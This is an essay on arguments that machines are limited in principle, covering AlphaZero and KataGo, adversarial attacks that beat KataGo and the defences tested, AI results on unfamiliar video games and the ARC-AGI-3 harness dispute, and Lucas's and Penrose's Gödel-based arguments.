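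AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but won because it was better at choosing which positions to examine. Stockfish's developers responded by adding a small neural network in 2020, and by 2024 they had removed the hand-written rules for evaluating positions altogether.

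Dreyfus was right that zeroing in matters and that hand-written rules would not capture it, at least in Go, where programmers had tried for decades and failed. But he was wrong to conclude that a digital computer could not do it, because he overlooked the possibility that a computer might acquire a skill that no programmer can state. In Turing's terms, AlphaZero has complete laws of behaviour, since every move comes from arithmetic on stored numbers, but nobody can write out its rules of conduct. One could even say that Leibniz was right, because the skill now exists as a formal object that anyone can copy to a disk, a theory of Go made up of millions of numbers that no human can read.

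### How an amateur beat a superhuman program

After 2016 Lee called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this remark with a 2022 win over KataGo by Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur. KataGo is a freely available program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero and is stronger than AlphaGo.

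He had learned how from another program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an *adversary* trained only to beat KataGo. In self-play, a program plays an opponent like itself, but the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it won.

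The first adversary exploited the fact that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass too early under the strict scoring rules of computer Go, and won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that did no search. After the researchers added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

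They repeated the attack against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won most games. Search is usually measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, and at that setting the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour a move on high-end home hardware, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

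The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player. *Human games*, the researchers' online record, includes two games in which Tony Wang, a novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and used its strategy himself. He won 14 games out of 15 against a highly ranked KataGo bot, and Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* notes that he had no computer help while playing. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

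*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post, concludes that the programs were never superhuman. Whether this is right depends on what "outperform" means. KataGo beats almost every human who plays normal Go, but it loses to a human who knows about the ring. A fair account of how good it is must include both facts.

KataGo's failure is nearly the reverse of what Dreyfus predicted, though it may seem to support him because the machine misses something an amateur can see at a glance. He expected machines to be good at explicit rules and bad at trained intuition. KataGo goes wrong because its trained intuition about rings is bad, and the human exploits this with a recipe that one person can explain to another. The premature passing is similar evidence against his prediction, because a single hand-written rule fixed it.

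### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer suspected that the network had learned a shortcut. It might judge a group's safety by passing information about liberties from stone to neighbouring stone. This method works in more than 99.9 per cent of positions but could fail when the chain of stones forms a loop. He was over 70 per cent confident in this general explanation. From December 2022, he started a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions containing such loops.

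The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new KataGo, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They kept attacking KataGo's official networks as those networks were trained on more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds of their own training, in which the defender trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. Finally, they built a Go program on a different type of network, a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly instead of working outwards from neighbouring points.

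| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these attacks used rings. The transformer result is evidence that the older type of network did not cause the weakness. Self-play remains a likely cause, since a program that plays only itself may never see the positions it misjudges. Another attacker used a completely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

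The defences did make attacks require more computation. One new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, so Tseng and colleagues think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the vulnerability. But KataGo lacked the ability to generalise, and its networks had to learn each variant almost from scratch. To a human the rings all look much alike, and a novice can learn to defend against them from a short explanation.

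The comparison with humans is a little unfair to the machine. The attacker could practise against a program that never changed, but nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a professional. People may also have blind spots that this kind of practice would expose. However, a human who lost to the same trick three times would start looking for the reason, while a frozen program would keep losing to it. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while attackers are still probing it, which would remove some of that difference.

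### The match of July 2026

It is unclear whether the ring still works against KataGo's latest networks, since there seems to be no published test of a newly trained attacker against a 2026 version. The best recent evidence about ordinary play is a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026 between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin began each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin asked for the handicap because he thinks "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

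The time rules also favoured him. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) (roughly "Korean 9-dan Shin Jin-seo defeats the AI KataGo!").

KataGo won the first game. Its second move was one humans don't usually play, and Shin estimated that it lost KataGo about a point. It also made a month of his preparation useless, which illustrates the limits of a prepared list of responses. Memorisation served him much better in the second game. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo opened with one of the very long standard sequences that entered human Go after AlphaGo. Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, which settled a quarter of the board while he was still ahead. Later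 he cut a large white group in two, despite his plan to avoid fighting, and won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points.

The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin couldn't be sure of consistently beating KataGo, even with two stones. The commentator Park Jung-sang credited ten years of training with AI, and thought that even three stones would have been difficult without it. The result is better for humans than many experts had expected, some of whom thought six stones might be necessary, but the best human still needs a head start.

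### What one game can tell us

Hofstadter's prediction failed because he assumed that beating everyone at chess would take general intelligence. Deep Blue could not play noughts and crosses. AlphaZero's learning method was more general, since it worked for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the network trained on Go learned nothing about chess. We therefore can't infer from a program's rank at one game that it can do anything else, though we might infer this about a person who learned the game in their spare time.

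The games do refute a more sweeping claim, that whatever experts know but can't put into words must be beyond a computer's reach. Anyone who defends a limit on performance now has to explain how other skills differ, and some really do. In chess and Go, unlike poker, the players can see the whole position. AlphaZero also had the exact rules from the start, so it could simulate any move exactly, and it could lose millions of games without harm while it learned. A driver facing a light that shows both red and green has no such simulator and can't safely make many mistakes. Success at Go is little evidence of how a machine would manage there, or even in a simple video game whose rules it has to work out for itself.

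## Video games with undisclosed rules

People who accept that machines have won at chess and Go often make the narrower claim that machines win only at games whose rules they have been given, or which they can practise millions of times, while a person can pick up a new game in minutes. They concede AlphaGo's skill but treat learning an unfamiliar game as a different ability that machines lack.

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, defended a version of this argument with several colleagues in a 2026 paper. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they wrote that a large language model faces "almost certain failure" at a game it has not seen before. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* explains their objections to each of the main methods. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from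 rewards, takes an enormous amount of practice, and the resulting skill is so specific that shifting the colours or positions on the screen can ruin it. Planning by search, as in chess programs, carries over better from game to game but needs a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models have trained on vast amounts of text but not on sequences of game positions and moves. When they do well at a famous game, it is often because somebody has written software specifically for that game that interprets the screen, manages the model's memory and carries out its actions.

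People learn new games faster partly because they already know a lot that helps. Togelius and his colleagues point out that good designers tailor games to human intuition and common sense, and that players have spent years handling objects before they pick up a controller. Babies take 18 to 24 months to learn to identify individual objects. The claim that a person learns a new game in minutes therefore leaves out years of earlier learning. According to Popular Science, a program that learns by reinforcement and seeks out novelty may need four million key presses to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while the average human usually works out even totally new mechanics in under 10 hours. Finishing a game and working out its mechanics are different achievements, but the gap is smaller than the phrase "millions of times" suggests, because the program presses about 30 keys a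 second.

Togelius and his colleagues propose testing whether an AI can play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without earlier training on them, after only as much playing time as a human would need. They say that researchers are "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this, and they doubt that current methods are suited to it. Even if they are right about current methods, that would not show that machines are limited in principle.

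Togelius had evidence for his pessimism. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* reports that after updating an older game benchmark for language models, he said they all "absolutely suck". *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, presents a benchmark of arcade-style games. The games are written in a special description language, so researchers can keep producing new ones and developers can't simply train on a fixed set.

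### A hundred games from the app stores

In February 2026, Ying, Truong and colleagues made a larger comparison with human players in *AI GAMESTORE*, using 100 games adapted from the Apple App Store and Steam. They started from a sample of 7,500, kept popular and highly rated games that suited a short test, and had a language model write simplified versions. People then played these versions and asked for corrections until the games worked and were reasonably fun. Rewriting the games avoided copyright problems and made the exact games less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

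The researchers recruited 106 people online, and each person played 10 games for two minutes per game. Seven *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text, played all 100 games three times. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. These models respond too slowly for live play, so the software paused the game every second while the model looked at screenshots, updated its notes and chose its actions for the next second. Each model also received a description of the game and its controls, so the rules were only partly undisclosed. The amount left to discover varied from game to game.

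The best models scored less than 10 per cent of the human average on most of the games. They also took 15 to 20 times as long as the humans, or 12 to 18 times according to another figure in the same paper. Elsewhere, Ying and colleagues report that the models scored under 30 per cent of the human baseline "on average", which seems to be a different result.

The two figures can both be right because the scores were uneven. On roughly two-thirds of the games the models made some progress, mostly reaching 10 to 30 per cent of the median human score, and they beat the median on a few easy ones. On the rest, about 30 to 40 per cent of the total, they scored under 1 per cent. If a model scored 150 on one game, 20 on five and 1 on four, where 100 is the human median, its ordinary average would be about 25. Its *geometric mean*, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would be only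 about 7, because very low scores pull it down much more. Ying and colleagues report the geometric mean as their main result, and the best model, GPT-5.2, reached 8.5. The 30 per cent figure is probably an ordinary average, or describes only the games on which the models made some progress.

Slow reactions don't explain the failures, since the models did about as badly on games that need no quick timing. They struggled most where a player has to remember earlier screens, plan several steps ahead or work out mechanics that the description leaves out. In many games they made early progress and then stalled, while the humans kept improving.

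A two-minute trial tests initial play more than mastery. Developers had also replaced the tested models several times by the autumn of 2026. Over the same period, scores on another set of unfamiliar games rose from almost zero to almost perfect.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, released the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small, turn-based, two-dimensional puzzle games. A human sees a grid of coloured cells, and a model receives each frame as text along with the current level number. Neither gets any instructions. The player has to discover by experimenting what the controls do, how the objects affect one another and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

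ARC Prize restricts access to its test games because the test depends on nobody having practised on them. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, it shows a "semi-private" set of 55 games only to trusted partners, mostly the big AI laboratories, and keeps a further set entirely on its own servers. The main published scores for commercial models come from the semi-private set, which has a small risk of leaking when a laboratory's model plays the games.

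The scoring rewards both success and *action efficiency*, meaning how few actions a player needs. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, defines the baseline for a level as the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If three people finish a level in 20, 30 and 70 actions and two give up, the baseline is 30. A model that finishes a level only after hundreds of random moves loses credit.

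The baseline is harder to match than the average person's performance, because it leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games doesn't mean that a typical human solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

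At the launch in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to ARC Prize's revised figures of April, which seemed to support Togelius strongly. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent. In September ARC Prize tested Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It scored 62.7 per cent in one and 99.9 per cent in the other.

### Why one model got two scores

The two tests used different *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools the model can use, what information it keeps between requests and what happens when the record of a session grows too long. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features keep the model's private reasoning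 between moves and condense long sessions into a summary (*compaction*).

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
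| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting. With the Standard harness, its scores differed by up to 45 points depending on the setting, and its best score was 34 points below its lowest with the Provider Adapter.

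In July, OpenAI had traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on these games partly to a lack of memory. The results had puzzled its engineers because the model had finished commercial games such as *Pokémon FireRed*. They found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

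The explanation is plausible and bears on Turing's plea for fair play, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in attributing a low score to the harness. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who lost that memory after every move and had only a few notes to go on would probably do badly too.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because a common interface allows fair comparisons between companies. It also thinks that a future *AGI* (artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently) should manage with the minimal version. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the figures come from different harnesses. On the same harness, Sol scores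 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent.

Better memory can't fully explain Astra's score. Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's own test and scored only 38.3 per cent, though that test used the public games, so the comparison is rough. Astra seems to play much better and also to benefit greatly from retaining its earlier reasoning.

Togelius complains about extra software, and he is right that performance can drop sharply without it. But the Provider Adapter contains general memory features, which TNW says any developer can use, and nothing about the rules of a particular game. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and the model wrote the game-specific software itself. For the maze, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The human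 testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports a similar result with a notoriously hard dungeon game. In January Kenny, a hobbyist, believed that a language model could win only with a meticulously handcrafted harness. In September Astra built its own harness, without any code from him, and won on its third attempt. This counts against the idea that a person always has to write the software that makes a model good at one game, but it isn't evidence about undisclosed rules, because Astra could consult outside information, including the game's source code.

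### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that models would remain less efficient than people, because even a successful model would need to explore much more. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as humans once they have worked out a game's mechanics.

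Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It developed a shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, how they affected one another and which actions to take in what order. One plan was to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. The notes are evidence that Astra had a working model of the game. They don't establish whether it understands the game in Searle's sense, but its score doesn't depend on that.

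Astra outperforms humans in success and number of moves, but not in price. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or roughly $12.78 per game before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Prices may fall quickly, and most of the testers' pay was for their time.

A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, may have gained the last tenth of a point. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* dates its release to 17 November 2026, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) (roughly "GPT-6.2 Astra gets 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but users point out flaws") reports that it was the first model to score 100 per cent. This would add almost nothing to the September result if the model used the Provider Adapter, but it would be a large advance with the Standard harness,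 because the score would not depend on OpenAI's memory features.

### Do models learn games as people do?

A machine could match people's scores and still learn quite differently. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines this using recordings of 32 people who learned simple grid games inside a brain scanner. The players saw coloured squares and had to discover what each colour did by playing. Eight language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families played the same games from text descriptions that also identified objects only by colour, though the models received some general hints about how grid games work and how to discover rules.

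The researchers counted how many steps each player took before first winning a level. The language models' counts were spread much like the humans'. On a measure of the gap between two distributions, where 0 means identical, the language models scored between 0.28 and 0.65. Two conventional reinforcement-learning programs scored over 3 because they needed orders of magnitude more practice. The fallback claim therefore describes the conventional programs quite well but the language models badly.

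The models were less reliable, however, solving between 11 and 65 per cent of their levels, while humans solved 75 per cent. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the models, because they had to win a level twice in a row before moving on, whereas the humans in the scanner moved on after a minute whether or not they had won.

After a first win, humans typically needed 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models needed between 45 and 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including detours, even when their written reasoning had described a shorter one. For example, a player who had gone to a locked door before fetching the key could go straight for the key the next time, but some models went to the door first again. This habit was weaker in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek ones, so it is probably not inherent to language models.

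The brain scans are weaker evidence about learning than they might seem. Botos and colleagues fed the models what each human player had seen, recorded the numbers inside the network and used them to predict activity in the player's brain. The predictions were about ten times better than those from the reinforcement learners. Even so, the correlation in visual areas was only about 0.07 to 0.10 for the strongest models, and 0.10 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation. Scans are noisy, and similar studies of people listening to stories have produced correlations in the same range.

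During this part of the study, the models only observed the game and did not reason or choose moves. Cutting the record of earlier play to a tenth of its length made little difference to the predictions. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match between models and brains is in how they represent the current state of a game, and that it doesn't extend to learning or planning. The evidence that models learn at a human pace comes from their play.

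### Which version of the claim has fallen

A machine can now learn an unfamiliar game without being told the rules or practising it millions of times. Astra did so on ARC-AGI-3, using fewer moves than most of the people who succeeded. Even its 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness is above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, though that estimate comes from a different set of games.

A defender could reply that Astra had practised earlier. OpenAI may have trained it on the public ARC games or on imitations of them, and it had certainly read more about games than any person could. Producing a machine that learns quickly may well take far more experience than raising a child who does. But the human testers also had years of relevant experience, and the amount of experience needed to produce a quick learner doesn't limit what it can learn afterwards.

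ARC-AGI-3 does not test Togelius's full challenge. ARC Prize stresses that its games have a narrow format, are deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same result) and have closed-ended mechanics and goals. It says that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that it is not claiming Astra is AGI. The games also wait for the player to act, while many commercial games don't. In an open-world game such as *Red Dead Redemption*, a player must react in time, keep track of events over many hours and decide what is worth doing. AI GameStore comes closer to that variety, but its published results are for GPT-5.2 and other models of that period, playing simplified games in two-minute trials.

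A large gain on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee a large gain on others. TNW reports that Astra's initial score on the Intelligence Index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, was no higher than that of the model it replaced. Testing the surviving version of the claim would require giving current models a wide range of new commercial games, letting them keep their memories, and allowing them the same playing time as people, including the time they spend thinking.

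## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Better scores on unfamiliar games can't settle whether machines are limited in principle, because anyone who believes they are can always ask for a harder game. A mathematical proof could settle it, and the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed to have one in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961). He used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that for every machine there is a truth of arithmetic that the machine can't prove but a human mind can see.

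### What Gödel proved

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems for arithmetic. Such a system has *axioms*, the statements it starts from, and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists three conditions a system must meet for the theorem to apply. There must be a mechanical way to check whether a list of statements is a proof. The system must be *consistent*, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. It must also contain a certain amount of arithmetic, roughly the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Any system that meets these conditions is *incomplete*, meaning that its language contains a statement it can neither prove nor disprove. The theorem does not apply to some useful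 systems, such as the arithmetic of addition alone, which can prove or disprove every statement in its own language.

Consistency matters because an inconsistent system proves everything. From P we can derive "P or Q", and from "P or Q" together with "not P" we can derive Q, whatever Q is.

Gödel constructed a statement that the system can't prove. He first turned statements into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has code 1 and the symbol = has code 2. The formula "0 = 0" then has the codes 1, 2, 1, which we can pack into the single number 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90. We can recover the formula by factorising 90. Lists of formulas get numbers in a similar way, so "this list is a proof of that formula" becomes a relation between two numbers. Gödel showed that the system can express this relation and verify it by calculation.

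Next he made a statement refer to itself. The formula "No number codes a proof of the statement you get by putting the number x into formula number x", where x marks a blank, has its own code number, which we can call k. Putting k into the blank gives "No number codes a proof of the statement you get by putting the number k into formula number k". The statement described there is this same statement, because we got it by putting k into formula number k. So the statement, which we can call G, amounts to "I am not provable in this system."

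Suppose the system proved G. Some number would then code the proof, and the system could verify this by calculation. It would then also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G. G is the statement that the system doesn't prove G, so G is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against reading Gödel's theorem as a discovery of truths that nobody can ever prove. The Gödel sentence G is unprovable only in the system it is about. We can add G to the axioms and prove it in one line, but the enlarged system then has a new unprovable sentence of its own.

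No consistent system of this sort can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second theorem, and as Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems*, it follows from carrying out the proof of the first theorem inside the system. The system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out. Its consistency can still be proved from outside the system, using further assumptions.

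### Lucas's contest

Lucas first treats a machine as a formal system. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. We can write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, so every statement the machine produces as true is a theorem of the resulting system. He allows the machine to make random choices, for instance by counting radioactive decays, as long as it chooses among permitted steps.

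He then describes a game in which the mechanist, who thinks that the mind is a machine, moves first and names a definite machine that is supposed to equal the mind. Lucas works out that machine's sentence G, which the machine can't prove but he can see is true. If the mechanist responds by naming an improved machine with G among its axioms, Lucas finds the new machine's sentence. Since Lucas can always reply, he concludes that no machine is equal to a mind. In *Satan stultified* (1968), he later described the argument as a "schema of disproof" for any particular version of mechanism, not a direct proof that the mind is more than a machine.

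Turing anticipated this argument in 1950, remarking that each such success is a petty triumph over one machine and that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas replied that he doesn't need to, because the mechanist has to claim that some single machine does everything a mind does. Lucas is right about that, since one difference between a mind and a machine is enough to refute the claim that they are equal.

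The mechanist might also build Lucas's method into the machine, since a program can find G from a description of the system. This "Goedelizing operator", as Lucas calls it, adds G as an axiom, then adds the enlarged system's Gödel sentence, and so on without end. Lucas answers that a finite rule generates even this infinite list, so the machine with the operator is another formal system, with a Gödel sentence that is not on the list.

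The mathematics is correct, but Lucas still has to find the new sentence and recognise that it is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher David Lewis objected that nobody has shown Lucas can do this in general. Lucas replied that he needs only one sentence to defeat any given machine. However, he must be able to find that sentence for every machine the mechanist might name, no matter how complicated.

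### What Lucas has to know about the machine

Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. Paul Benacerraf illustrates this in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) with a machine named Maud, which can apply Gödel's argument to itself and prove "if Maud is consistent, then G". To go further than Maud, Lucas has to assert G without that condition, and for that he has to know that Maud is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had raised the problem of consistency with Lucas before the 1961 paper appeared.

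This knowledge can be very hard to get. Suppose the mechanist's machine has the usual axioms of arithmetic plus Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture when Lucas wrote. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample. The machine can prove this by checking all the smaller primes, so it is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all the machine's axioms are true, so it is consistent. Lucas therefore can't tell whether this machine's G is true without first finding out whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, and Gödel's theorem doesn't help him with that.

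Lucas answers that the machine in the contest is supposed to model a human mind, so it is consistent if we are. The question is then whether we are consistent. Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including G, so Lucas would have no unprovable sentence to defeat it with.

Lucas grants that people contradict themselves, but he says that these are mistakes, not "set policies". When we notice a contradiction we give up one side of it, whereas an inconsistent system would affirm anything at all. This is a fair description of how people behave, but it doesn't show that they are consistent, because they might hold a contradiction that nobody has noticed yet. Lucas points out that the naive theory of sets, which was deeply embedded in common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. He concludes that we must assume our own consistency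 if thought is to be possible at all, but even if we must, the assumption could be false.

Machines can also correct their mistakes. Lucas thought that a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results, but the logician Albert Visser's *Meeting on Neutral Ground* (2020) describes one that weakens the contrast between machines and people. It lists theorems of arithmetic, and if it ever derives 0 = 1, it discards one of the axioms it used and everything that depended on that axiom. The theorems that remain in the long run are consistent by design, and ordinary arithmetic can prove this.

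If arithmetic is consistent, Visser's machine never withdraws anything and proves its own consistency in this sense. Gödel's second theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a system described as a plain list of theorems, without withdrawals. The machine still has a Gödel sentence that it can't prove. But if human consistency just means that we are prepared to retract errors, Lucas can no longer say that only minds can vouch for their own consistency.

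### A machine that can't identify its own program

Benacerraf also worked out what Gödel's theorems do exclude. They show that no machine can meet all three of these conditions:

1. I can prove that the machine's theorems include basic arithmetic.
2. I can prove that everything the machine proves is something I can prove.
3. The machine can prove everything that I can prove.

Benacerraf assumes that I can prove only truths. I can then prove from the first two conditions that the machine is consistent. The third condition implies that the machine can also prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

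Lucas rejects the third condition, but we could equally well reject one of the others. I may be a machine with such a complicated program that I can't find out what it is. Even if a brain scanner could print out my program, I might have no proof that every statement it will ever produce is true. Benacerraf concludes that if he is a Turing machine, his nature prevents him from obeying the injunction "know thyself".

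According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him work out the Gödel sentence of a complicated machine. They could help with the length of the calculation, but he would still need to know that the machine is consistent. Lucas did grant Benacerraf's more general point that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, likewise holds that Gödel's theorems alone don't refute mechanism, and attributes this view to Gödel and other leading logicians. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that are absolutely unsolvable. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls Lucas's argument "a thoroughly dead horse".

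The argument applies even less well to present-day language models. If we count everything a model asserts as its theorems, the system is almost certainly inconsistent, because language models make mistakes and contradict themselves. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent systems. We could instead describe the arithmetic the computer carries out to run the model, which may well form a consistent system. But its theorems are about which numbers end up in which parts of the memory, not about what the model asserts. Turing said in 1947 that we can't use theorems like Gödel's to judge how much intelligence a machine may show if it makes no claim to be infallible.

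### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia, following a summary by the philosopher David Chalmers, sets out the new version roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is *sound*, meaning that it leads only to truths. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is the system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F".
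3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence, although on our supposition F′ captures my reasoning. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

This version has the advantage that I don't have to examine the machine, because supposing that I am F gives me the information about it. But step 2 now requires me to know that I am sound, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Chalmers considers this the argument's weakest point and tries to show that assuming that I know I am sound leads to a contradiction by itself.

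There is also historical evidence against it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error until 1890. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable, and that his argument concerns only what mathematicians regard as "unassailably true". The computer scientist Drew McDermott finds this too vague. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof for eleven years, so feeling certain of a statement doesn't show that it is beyond doubt.

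Penrose went on to argue that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, protein structures in cells, and that understanding it may take a revolution in physics. Fox bases his physical version of the Church–Turing thesis partly on the fact that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. Known quantum effects could therefore make a brain faster, but they couldn't let it do what no computer can, as Penrose's argument requires. If brains did exploit some undiscovered physics, engineers might learn to exploit it too, and the limit would then apply only to computers of the present kind.

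### Turning the contest round

In an early reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. Whiteley wrote that Lucas's argument looked like a "logical conjuring-trick". He turned the trick on its inventor with a sentence along these lines:

> Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

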